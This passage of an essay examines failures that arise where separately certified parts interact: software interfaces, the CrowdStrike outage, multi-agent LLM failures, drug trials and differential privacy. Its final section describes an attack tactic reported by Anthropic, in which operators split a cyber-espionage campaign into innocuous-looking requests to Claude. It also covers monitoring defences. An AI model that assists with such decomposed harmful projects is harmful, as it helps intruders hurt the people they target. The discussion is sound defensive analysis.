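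Incident reports rarely explain such problems at the code level, so Tang and colleagues also examined seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They sampled 360 reports of serious problems and found 120 failures of this kind. One involved Spark, which analyses data, and HDFS, which stores files. HDFS gave the size of compressed files as −1, but Spark treated negative file sizes as invalid, so jobs that used compressed files failed. The developers changed Spark to accept −1. Any other program that rejects negative sizes could still fail in the same way.

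The researchers sampled only reports that named at least two of the seven systems, so the figure of 120 in 360 does not mean that a third of all software failures arise between systems. They also give a figure of 37 per cent for open-source software, which comes from an older collection of 105 problems that other researchers had already labelled as possibly involving several systems. The 20 per cent for cloud incidents is the closest to an overall rate, but it covers mostly severe incidents because providers seldom publish reports on minor ones.

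Many interaction failures go unnoticed because nobody tests for them. Only 6 per cent of Spark's integration tests involved other systems it depends on. Tang and colleagues found 15 discrepancies with a simple test that stored data through Spark or Hive, a system that manages tables, and read it back through either one. Xu (2024), a co-author, argued in a talk that individual systems are becoming simpler and easier to verify while the interactions between them become more complex.

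### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike sent more than 8 million Windows computers into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's program, called a sensor, watches for attacks from inside the core of the operating system. The company sends new detection rules separately so it can respond to new attacks without replacing the program.

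CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that the company had introduced in February:

1. A definitions file stated that each rule of this type could examine 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests used a wildcard, which matches anything, for input 21. The sensor therefore never needed to look at that input, and the tests passed. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used a wildcard there and worked normally.
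3. On 19 July, the company released a rule that required a particular value in input 21. A program called the Content Validator checked the rule against the definitions file, which allowed 21 inputs, and approved it.
4. The sensor tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The Content Validator checked the rule correctly against a specification, but the specification did not describe the sensor on customers' computers. Microsoft also tests each new version of the sensor for certification, but only with the rule files available at the time, so those tests could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

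### One failure, several possible causes

CrowdStrike's report lists six findings. The company had not checked that the two input counts matched, and the sensor lacked a check to stop it reading past the end of the list. The developers had tested too few kinds of rule, and the Content Validator relied on the wrong count. CrowdStrike had neither run the new rules on the sensor itself before releasing them nor released them in stages. A researcher who had to choose a single cause could reasonably record a programming error, an interface fault or inadequate testing. HSE's percentages depend on such choices because they show only the primary cause of each incident, as Adelard's *Learning from incidents* (2002) explains.

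"Missing requirement" is an especially easy label to apply in hindsight, because for almost any failure someone can propose a requirement that would have ruled it out. After the CrowdStrike outage, for example, anyone could propose that the sensor must survive a rule with too many inputs. The label therefore tells us little about what the engineers should have known beforehand. A stricter test is whether any document written before the failure already ruled out the behaviour. By that test, the CrowdStrike outage was not caused by a missing requirement, because the definitions file specified 21 inputs and the sensor's code did not provide them.

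Repairs can also mislead readers about causes. Lutz and Mikulski found that 11 of the critical flight reports led to new software requirements. In four of these, the software was making up for hardware that had failed or deteriorated. For example, when a damaged solar array could not deploy properly, engineers added a software function, so the report counts as the discovery of a requirement even though the array had broken. According to NASA (2013), this happens often because software is usually the only part of a spacecraft that engineers can still change during final assembly and launch preparations, and almost the only part they can change in flight. The same article reports that most of the 130 root causes examined in one NASA review came from a poor understanding of the requirements or design of a function or interface.

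In a NASA list of significant software failures, Prokop (2024) avoids part of the problem by sorting the failures by how the system first misbehaved. Prokop also cautions that the root causes may not all lie in software. The list includes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software followed its requirements, and the 2019 test flight of Starliner, Boeing's spacecraft for carrying astronauts.

NASA put less weight on requirements in its account of Starliner. In a statement quoted by Quartz, the agency said that breakdowns in design and coding had introduced the defects, and that testing had missed them "despite their detectability". Doug Loverro, who led human spaceflight at NASA, did not know whether the software contained two errors or hundreds. He also admitted in Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* that NASA's oversight had been insufficient. If the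 defects were detectable, as NASA said, better checking before the flight could have prevented at least some of the trouble.

### Teams of AI agents

The choice of categories has an even larger effect in studies of AI agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of runs in which several language-model agents shared a task such as writing a program. The seven systems they tested failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. After reading about 150 records, the researchers defined 14 kinds of failure. Three people labelled 15 records and refined the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. An OpenAI model then labelled the full collection, with an agreement of 0.77 with the human experts.

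Adding up the published percentages gives 44 per cent for "system design issues", 32 per cent for misalignment between agents and 24 per cent for poor verification. An earlier version of the paper called the first group "specification issues" and put it at 42 per cent, according to Agent Communications Vault's *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* The earlier name could mislead readers into blaming bad specifications for two-fifths of the failures. Nearly two-thirds of the group consists of agents repeating steps or not noticing that they had finished. Most of the rest consists of agents disobeying the task or their assigned role, which means that an instruction existed and the agent did not follow it.

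Cemri and colleagues also concentrated on failures that better system design might prevent, so their categories were likely to make design look important. *MASLab* (2025) used simpler categories on a single system and got a different result. Answers in the wrong format made up 22 per cent of the failures on a set of science questions and 57 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, even though the model was the same. MASLab had chosen this system because its results were unusual. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets a failure have several labels because causes often interact.

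Experiments are more informative than these percentages. One of the systems, ChatDev, wrote a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess, because the agents reviewing it had made only superficial checks. Cemri and colleagues kept the underlying model the same but added a step in which ChatDev checks its work against the overall goal. They report that its success rate on a set of programming tasks improved by 15.6 per cent. Because only the system's design changed, this is fairly direct evidence that the original design was causing failures. Many tasks still failed, and newer models may fail differently from those used in the experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

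### What late testing leaves out

Even if failures were categorized perfectly, the share due to requirements would depend on how well people had checked everything else. Suppose a project starts with 800 programming faults and 200 faults in its requirements and interfaces. Checks on the individual parts can find only the programming faults.

| Programming faults found by checks on the parts | Programming faults left | Requirement and interface faults left | Share due to requirements and interfaces |
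|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 90% | 80 | 200 | 71% |
| 99% | 8 | 200 | 96% |
| All | 0 | 200 | 100% |

The requirements are equally bad in every row. Their share of the remaining faults rises only because the programming gets better. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around verified protocols therefore do not show that the surrounding code was unusually poor. Similarly, if more chips now fail where verified blocks meet, one reason could be that engineers check the blocks more thoroughly.

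The Voyager and Galileo errors are a selected sample for the same reason. They came from integration and system testing, so they exclude mistakes that programmers had already found in their own parts. This is a problem for finding out where mistakes begin. It matters less for deciding whether to rely on certified parts, because that decision depends on the faults that remain after the checks. But it depends on how many remain and how much harm they could do, and a percentage shows neither. If a project has two remaining faults, both in its requirements, then requirements account for 100 per cent of them, but the project may still be very safe.

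This objection applies less to Lutz's finding that safety-related errors came more often from inadequate requirements, while other errors came more often from the design stage. Engineers found both groups during the same late tests, so the timing of the tests cannot explain the difference by itself. Another possible explanation is that programmers tested the safety-critical functions more carefully from the start, which would have removed more of the ordinary mistakes there and left a larger share of requirement errors.

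Late tests and failure reports also have gaps. Tang and colleagues found crashes in 89 of the 120 open-source failures they studied, but they acknowledge that users are more likely to notice and report a crash than a wrong result with no obvious sign of failure. A tracking system can also overstate problems by counting harmless errors. According to Orr (2015), Space Shuttle engineers sometimes released software to a laboratory and to the crew's training simulator before they had finished verifying it. The programme's records then drew attention to errors found during normal verification, although most of these posed no risk to the crew.

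### Which of these failures a check could have prevented

Together, these studies show that requirements and integration faults survive competent testing in very different fields, and that they can disable a spacecraft's instruments or a large cloud service. None of the studies shows that these faults cause most system failures. How much these faults weaken the case for certified subtasks depends on whether anyone could have written a check for them in advance.

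CrowdStrike's engineers could have checked the interface before the outage. On the day of the outage, they developed a check that compares the number of inputs a rule type defines with the number the sensor supplies, and it was in use eight days later. Trying to prove that the sensor never reads outside its own data would also have exposed the danger, because the proof would have failed until somebody added the missing test. Although the outage was an integration failure, certifying either the interface or the sensor alone could have prevented the crash.

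The problem between Spark and HDFS would have taken more preparation to catch, because a machine would have needed a shared specification to check both systems against, one that defined what a file size means and whether it can be −1. Tang and colleagues believe that such specifications could prevent many of the failures they studied, but note that writing them takes a lot of work. They also found a sensible place to start, in the connectors, which are the modules that link one system to another. Connectors make up less than 5 per cent of the code, but changes to them fixed 68 of the 115 failures that developers repaired.

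One of the spacecraft that Lutz and Mikulski studied temporarily lost its ability to work out its position when debris blinded it. Nobody had imagined this event, so no check could have covered it, and the engineers wrote requirements for dealing with debris only afterwards. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue that engineers of complicated systems keep learning the requirements after the system is in use. A specification fixed at the start, so that an AI can prove its answers against it, will not include what they learn later.

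How people divide the work can make such gaps harder to notice. Because so many interface faults came from poor communication between teams, Lutz recommended dividing responsibility for a project "without modularizing communication" about it. NASA (2026) gives similar advice about hazards that pass from one project to another, and recommends consistent verification of the safeguards against them. An oracle that receives one specification at a time and knows nothing about the rest of the project can't take part in this communication. A human engineer who received the specification for CrowdStrike's rules might have asked a colleague what the sensor did with input 21.

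## Why do drugs that pass every laboratory test usually fail in patients?

CrowdStrike's engineers could have asked a colleague what the sensor did with input 21, but nobody can tell a drug company in advance whether a new drug will help patients. The company has to divide that question into smaller ones that laboratories can answer. Of the drugs that get favourable answers to all of them and enter human trials, only about one in 15 reaches the market.

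### From a protein to a patient

To develop a drug for a disease that gradually scars the lungs, for example, researchers first look for a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease, and then for a molecule that blocks it. They test the molecule on the isolated protein (an assay), on cells and on animals, and then in three phases of human trials.

| Step | What a good result establishes | What it takes for granted |
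|---|---|---|
| Target | The protein is unusually active in scarred lungs | The protein causes the scarring and isn't a result of it |
| Assay | The molecule blocks the protein in a test tube | It will reach the protein in a living lung and block it there |
| Cell model | Treated cells produce less scar tissue | Cells in a dish behave like cells in a diseased lung |
| Animal model | Mice with injured lungs develop less scarring | A recent injury in a mouse resembles a disease that takes years to develop in people |
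| Toxicology | Animals tolerate the drug | People will react as the animals did |
| Phase I | People tolerate the drug at certain doses | Those doses are high enough to affect the disease |
| Phase II | Patients' lungs seem to work better over some months | The result will hold in more patients and for longer |
| Phase III | Patients do better than on a placebo or an existing treatment | The measured benefit matters to patients, and future patients will resemble those in the trial |

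Phase I trials usually involve 20 to 100 people, phase II trials up to several hundred, and phase III trials 300 to 3,000, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which takes these numbers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The entries in the last column are world assumptions in Zave and Jackson's sense. If an untrusted AI proposed the molecule, a laboratory could confirm the assay result without trusting the AI, but confirming the result would not make those assumptions any more certain.

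### Multiplying the phases

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates for 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug against one disease. The last column of the table applies these rates to 1,000 programmes.

| Stage | Success rate | Programmes left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
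| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

The overall rate is therefore 6.7 per cent. Earlier editions of the same analysis gave 10.4 per cent in 2014, 9.6 per cent in 2016 and 7.9 per cent for 2011 to 2020. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) found industry-wide success rates unchanged from the year before.

"Success" here means that a programme moved to the next stage, so the failures include drugs that work but that companies abandoned because they wouldn't sell. Cancer drugs, which make up a growing share of programmes, succeed only 4.7 per cent of the time, partly because many companies pursue similar drugs. Companies have also become stricter in phase I, where the success rate fell from over 75 per cent in 2006–08 to below 40 per cent in 2021–23 as more of them used the phase to look for early signs that a drug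 works. Success rates in later phases fell too, although stopping weak drugs sooner should have raised them.

Phase II has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first serious test of whether the drug helps patients, and it tests many of the assumptions behind the laboratory work at once. Researchers may have chosen the wrong target, but Shaywitz (2026) points out in *AI in Drug R&D* that too little of the drug may have reached the diseased tissue, or the trial may have been badly designed. Finding a molecule that binds to the target is the obstacle much less often than it used to be.

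Phase II is also where improvement would help most. Raising its success rate by ten percentage points would lift the overall rate from 6.7 to 9.1 per cent, while the same gain in phase III would lift it only to 7.9 per cent. Shaywitz and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) by modelling equal improvements in speed, cost and success across the whole process.

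### How often animal results lead to a treatment

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of earlier systematic reviews from many fields of medicine and found that about one in 20 treatments tried in animals went on to win approval for use in people. *The 5% Problem* explains that a treatment can also fail because money runs short, it is hard to manufacture or the trial is poor, so the 5 per cent is not the share of animal experiments that give the right answer. However, if a treatment worked safely in animals and then proved useless or toxic in people, the prediction from animals was wrong.

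Many treatments that look promising in animals never reach clinical trials. *Animal to human translation*, a review of earlier research, describes a study of 101 articles that reported promising new treatments or preventive measures based on animal data. Only 16 of these reached clinical trials, and 12 of those had a positive result. Most of the loss in that sample therefore came before any trial could show whether the animal results applied to people.

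Results are worse for sudden injuries, which researchers often study in rats and mice. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 animal studies of these injuries and found that 20 per cent had led to human trials for the same or a related condition. Among the 83 drugs with enough information to classify, only three were clear successes, meaning new drugs that regulators approved for the condition modelled in the animals. Another 29 had approval for other conditions.

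### Better tests or more tests

Drug companies have become far more efficient at many of the early steps. Testing a collection of compounds against a protein costs about a tenth of what it did in the mid-1990s, and sequencing DNA is over a billion times faster than in the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) offers an explanation based on predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of drug candidates matches their ranking on a later, more reliable measure, such as success in patients. The paper expresses this as a correlation, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

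In their model, every candidate has a test score and a patient score, which measures how well it would work in patients. Both scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a candidate needs a patient score of at least 2.33 to succeed, and about one in 100 has it. If the company selects the 0.01% of candidates with the highest test scores, their test scores will average about 3.96. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.4, their patient scores will average 0.4 × 3.96, or about 1.58, so most will fall below 2.33 and fail.

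Testing ten times as many candidates would raise the average test score of those selected only to 4.48, and their average patient score to 1.79, because extreme scores are so rare. Improving the correlation between test and patient scores from 0.4 to 0.5, while still testing 10,000 candidates, would raise the average patient score to 1.98. The table shows how many selected candidates would succeed under the same model.

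| Correlation with success in patients | Candidates tested for each one selected | Selected candidates that would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 100,000 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 1,000,000 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | about 35% |

Raising the correlation between test results and patient outcomes by 0.1 helps about as much here as testing a hundred times more candidates. Scannell and Bosley say most people in drug discovery would regard such a gain as too small to notice. When the test is very poor, even testing a hundred times more candidates achieves almost nothing.

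Using several tests doesn't remove the problem. In another of their examples, one candidate in ten would succeed, and a company applies four tests in a row, each of which passes the top tenth. If all the correlations are 0.9, the company has to screen 22 candidates for each good one it finds, and 9 per cent of those it selects are bad. If they are all 0.3, it has to screen about 739, and 52 per cent are bad. Adding a test can even make the selection worse if its results agree closely with those of an earlier test but poorly with results in patients. For example, a new cell model whose results match those from mice may have the same faults as the mouse tests.

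Scannell and Bosley suspect that good disease models fall out of use because they lead to effective drugs, after which researchers move on to diseases whose models predict less well. This would explain why costs rose while the technology improved, but it remains a hypothesis because companies rarely measure most of the correlations involved. The exact numbers depend on the assumed bell curves, although other distributions often gave similar results.

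### Evidence from human genes

Researchers can choose better drug targets by starting with evidence from people. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a certain protein less active. If they develop a disease less often than others, a drug that blocks the protein may also protect people without the variant. Researchers found the cholesterol target PCSK9 this way.

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drugs with genetic support for their mechanism are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The advantage grows with confidence that researchers have identified the right gene, but hardly depends on how strongly the genetic variant affects the disease. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* likewise reports that trials that stopped early had less genetic support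 than other trials.

The size of the advantage is less certain. *ct-validation* reproduced it almost exactly with the original trial data and got much the same answer with different genetic data. But the ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.6 when the analysis used a combined set of openly available trial records. One of the open sources alone gave 2.92, so the estimate depends heavily on which trials researchers count and how they combine the records.

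If 5 per cent of programmes without genetic support succeeded, then 13 per cent of those with it would succeed at a ratio of 2.6, and 7.5 per cent at a ratio of 1.5. Most would still fail in either case. The comparisons also cover finished programmes, whether or not anyone had used genetics to choose the target. According to *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, it is therefore unclear how much a company would gain by using genetics to choose future targets.

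AstraZeneca tried to improve the whole series of choices by judging projects against its "5R" criteria: the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Chancellor credits such criteria with raising the probability of success and thinks they helped produce the company's long run of approvals since then.

That run is weak evidence for the criteria, because a company that changes how it selects drugs usually changes other things at the same time, such as its staff and the diseases it works on. Companies are also most likely to rewrite their criteria after a bad period, when results would probably improve anyway. A company can also raise its success rate by taking fewer risks. Chancellor warns that if every programme were designed to succeed, companies would develop only close copies of existing drugs. A fairer test would apply the old and new criteria to similar projects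 over the same period, but few companies would pay for projects they expected to fail.

### How AI-designed drugs have done

Scannell and Bosley's argument implies that an AI that designs molecules faster will help much less than one that predicts what happens in patients, and the early results fit this.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found a phase I success rate of 80 to 90 per cent. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* reports that 21 of 24 molecules succeeded. With so few molecules, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69 to 96 per cent, but even 69 per cent is well above Chancellor's 47 per cent. The phase II success rate was 40 per cent, which City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) calls comparable to the rate for conventional drugs.

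Roland found a similar pattern among small companies. Their AI-enabled programmes had a 75 per cent success rate in phase I over the latest three years, substantially higher than that of programmes without AI at companies of the same type and size. In phase II, the two groups did about equally well. The largest share of the AI-enabled programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. A better molecule could make a drug easier to tolerate without making the target any more relevant to the disease.

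PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable figure, reporting that 45 per cent of phase II programmes at AI-focused companies advanced, compared with 29 per cent across the industry. The data are limited, and Roland's comparison is fairer because it matches companies by size. A small company with only one or two drugs may also have more reason to continue after a doubtful result.

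The samples will grow. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed phase I. But as of October 2026, the FDA had not given full approval to any drug discovered or designed by AI (IntuitionLabs, 2026). The closest candidate is zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. AIAIAI.FYI notes that people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

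Some failures have followed the usual pattern. Recursion's drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working, as Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

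The most interesting test is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says AI both identified the target and designed the molecule. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company had a candidate ready for preclinical work in 18 months, where traditional methods would have taken three to four years. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* reports that in a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. The result is promising, but the patients were divided among several groups, so each group was small.

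In September 2026, Insilico began giving the drug to patients in a phase III trial that will treat 320 people for 52 weeks and run until about the end of 2029. The trial's main measure is again lung capacity, so even a clear success would leave some doubt about how much longer patients live. Insilico's chief scientific officer, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, mainly because too few have completed late-stage trials.

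### What regulators accept instead of animals

Since December 2022, US law has not required animal tests before human trials. Companies can instead submit evidence from human cells, chips that imitate an organ, or computer models. In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal tests, starting with antibody drugs.

Such methods could predict patients' responses better than mice do, especially for diseases that depend on something unique to humans. But permission to use a method isn't evidence that it predicts better, and using a chip lined with human lung cells still requires assuming that those cells behave as they would in a patient.

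The FDA is also working out when to rely on AI. Singh describes draft guidance from January 2025 that sets out seven steps for companies to show that a model is credible for a particular use. The guidance covers evidence that supports regulatory decisions, but not early discovery. In December 2025, the agency qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, a program that helps specialists score liver biopsies. The tool helps measure patients' disease but doesn't predict whether a drug will work.

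Some companies want to predict the outcome of the trial itself. BioinvestGPT simulates patients who match a trial's entry criteria and gives them a simulated drug. It shared forecasts for several trials with Reuters before the results were known, and five of the first six were correct, according to Emirates 24|7's *Can AI predict drug trial failures before they happen?* It predicted that Novartis's muscle disease drug del-desiran would have no significant benefit, and the drug later missed its goal in a late-stage trial. Coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about 11 per cent of the time, so many more forecasts are needed to show how well the method works.

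### The difference from an interface fault

In the fault between Spark and HDFS, each program also worked as designed. But people had written both programs, so the developers could look up what −1 meant in each, agree on one meaning and have a machine check it. Researchers can't look up how a lung disease works in the same way. They could write "blocking this protein slows the scarring" as an axiom and prove from it that the drug will help, but the proof would provide no evidence that the axiom is true.

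Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins, but not of patients. He was speaking with Ren about AI drug discovery at a conference in Shanghai, City News Service reports. Shaywitz relates a similar argument by Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro. An AI that writes code gets quick feedback from a compiler, whereas the final test of a drug may take years and cost millions, and more computing power can't make a slow disease progress faster.

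An earlier measurement, such as the level of a chemical in the blood, could shorten the wait if it reliably predicted how patients would do. Researchers first have to establish that it does by following enough patients to compare the early measurement with what eventually happens to them. Shaywitz adds that a company has less reason to pay for this work than for a new molecule, because its competitors could use the measurement too.

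## Can harmless certified pieces add up to a dangerous whole?

Two drugs that have each helped patients in trials and won approval can be dangerous when taken together. Flucytosine treats serious fungal infections. The body turns some of it into fluorouracil, a toxic substance that an enzyme normally breaks down. Brivudine, a treatment for shingles, blocks that enzyme. *Pharmacokinetics of antifungal drugs* therefore warns doctors never to give the two together, and to wait at least four weeks after the last dose of brivudine before starting flucytosine. A trial of either drug alone would not have revealed the danger.

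The same interaction can also be useful. The cancer drug S-1 combines a source of fluorouracil with a substance that blocks the enzyme, so that more fluorouracil stays in the tumour for longer, according to *Phase II study of S-1, a novel oral fluorouracil*. A rule against blocking the enzyme would protect patients on flucytosine but also prohibit S-1.

Some harms add up. If a patient takes 3 grams of paracetamol in tablets and another 2 grams in a cold remedy, anyone who reads the two labels can see that the total exceeds the usual adult limit of 4 grams a day. Adding doses would not reveal the danger of taking flucytosine with brivudine, because that danger comes from one drug's effect on the other. Certifying that each piece is harmless can show that the whole is harmless only if the harms add up.

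### Telephone features

Telephone engineers call this problem feature interaction. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives two examples in which every feature works as described. In the first, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has blocked all calls from Alice. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature replaces her number with Bob's, so Carol's phone rings. In the second, Bob emails Alice from an anonymous address and turns on an automatic holiday reply. Alice's next message triggers a reply from his real address, and she learns who he is.

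In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) examined eight common telephone features and found 37 interactions among 20 of their 28 possible pairs. Engineers can check 28 pairs, but three features may conflict even if no two of them do, so larger groups need checking too. Eight features form 247 groups of two or more, and twenty subtasks form more than a million.

Even with a full list of interactions, someone has to decide which ones are faults. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should go through to Carol. If Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, and Carol is his secretary, her calls should not go through to Carol. The forwarding settings are the same in both cases, so no check of the features can determine whether Carol should get Alice's calls.

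The telephone network usually resolved such conflicts by turning one feature off. Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling, for example, both relied on a brief press of the hook, so customers could not use both at once. Turning a feature off is safe, but customers lose something they paid for.

### Where harm can be added up exactly

Suppose the hospital lets researchers ask how many of its patients fit a given description. One asks how many patients have hepatitis, and the answer is 212. Another asks how many patients other than the mayor have it, and the answer is 211. Neither number identifies anyone, but together they reveal that the mayor has hepatitis.

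Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to every answer. It also measures how much each answer can reveal about one person. The measure is the privacy loss, ε (epsilon). Take any two versions of the database that differ only in one person's record, and any set of possible answers. The method has privacy loss ε if

P(answer in the set, first version) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in the set, second version)

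For a count, the hospital can do this by adding noise that averages 1/ε in size. If ε is 0.1, the answers are typically off by about 10, so the two researchers might receive 219 and 204. Since e^0.1 is about 1.1, no single answer can change anyone's odds that the mayor has hepatitis by more than a factor of about 1.1. Odds of 1 to 1,000 could rise to at most about 1.1 to 1,000.

The losses add across queries, a rule that *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) calls basic composition. After 100 queries at 0.1 each, the total loss is at most 10, so the odds can grow by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. Odds of 1 to 1,000 could then become 22 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent. Asking the same question 100 times is one way to get there, because the noise mostly cancels and the average is typically off by only about one patient.

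But 100 answers rarely all point in the same direction, so the real loss is usually smaller. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this fact to prove a tighter bound in 2010, according to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022). For *k* queries, *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the total as

ε′ = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)

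Here δ′ is a small probability that the loss exceeds the bound. The table sets it at 1 in 100,000 and shows the most the odds could change.

| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 times | 5.1 times |
| 50 | 148 times | 50 times |
| 100 | 22,000 times | 350 times |
| 200 | 485 million times | 7,300 times |

The basic rule is better for ten queries, but for 100, the tighter bound limits the mayor's odds to about 0.35 to 1, or 26 per cent. Later researchers found the best possible bound. In examples from *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), the 2010 formula gives a total loss 30 to 40 per cent higher than necessary.

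The hospital can therefore set a privacy budget, such as a total ε of 1, and stop answering queries when it runs out. At 0.1 per query, the basic rule allows ten queries. To allow 100, the hospital would have to lower ε to 0.01 per query. The noise would then average 100 in magnitude, making a count of 212 nearly useless.

### Why the budget works

A budget needs a measure of harm, and ε is one that holds whatever else the recipient knows. An exact count of 212 looks harmless by itself, but it has no finite ε because someone could combine it with the right second number to expose a patient. Differential privacy therefore requires much more than a certificate that an answer is harmless on its own.

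The hospital also sees every query and can refuse the next one. If a second hospital holds the same patient's record and has its own budget of 1, each hospital limits the change in odds to a factor of 2.7, but someone who uses up both budgets could change the odds by a factor of up to 7.4 without either hospital knowing.

Most other harms have no equivalent of ε. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a diagram of a hospital's network, a list of the software on each machine and the night rota for the IT staff. A maintenance contractor could need all three, but they would also help an intruder. Certificates could show that each document is accurate, but we have no measure of how much each one contributes to a break-in. If a reviewer gives each document a harm score of zero, the total is zero whether the request comes from a contractor or an intruder. Similarly, two systems that are secure separately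 can leak information once they are connected.

### Splitting up a harmful project

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that people can misuse a combination of AI models even when each model is safe by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation whose operators presented their work to Claude as a series of innocuous tasks. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

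According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the campaign's way of operating had spread by September 2026 to every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate their work, and no longer in technical skill. The sample includes only people who were caught, so it may miss those who disguised their projects best.

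Checking each request in isolation can't detect a project whose pieces are harmless individually but dangerous together. The main alternatives differ in how much of the project they reveal.

| Remedy | What the reviewer can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the whole plan | All the subtasks the customer lists, and the stated purpose | Subtasks the customer leaves out; a false purpose |
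| Limits per customer | One customer's total use of one provider | Use under other names or with other providers |
| Records shared between providers | Use of every provider that takes part | Work with other providers or on the customer's own computers |

### Reviewing the whole plan

A reviewer with the whole plan can ask what the pieces would do together and whether the stated purpose is true. If someone claims to be the hospital's contractor, the reviewer can call the hospital. Reviewing the whole plan is the only one of the three remedies that can stop a project before the AI has answered anything.

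Companies have good reason to object to showing an AI provider their plans, which might reveal an unreleased product or a legal strategy. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies, especially in regulated industries, wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees, who are already cleared to see material such as drug-safety reports. Employee review protects confidentiality, but a company planning harm would be reviewing its own plan.

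Expert review is also expensive. A provider could reserve it for dangerous fields and use software to look for suspicious patterns elsewhere. When Anthropic let Claude operate computers, it needed to distinguish people testing a website's buttons from people running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The individual clicks look the same. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a system in which a model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then summarises hundreds of those summaries together, usually from one user. People review the users whose overall pattern looks harmful.

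Anthropic's staff judged 96 per cent of the first-level summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned. But Sumers and colleagues say it is harder to measure the quality of the second-level summaries, which reveal the pattern.

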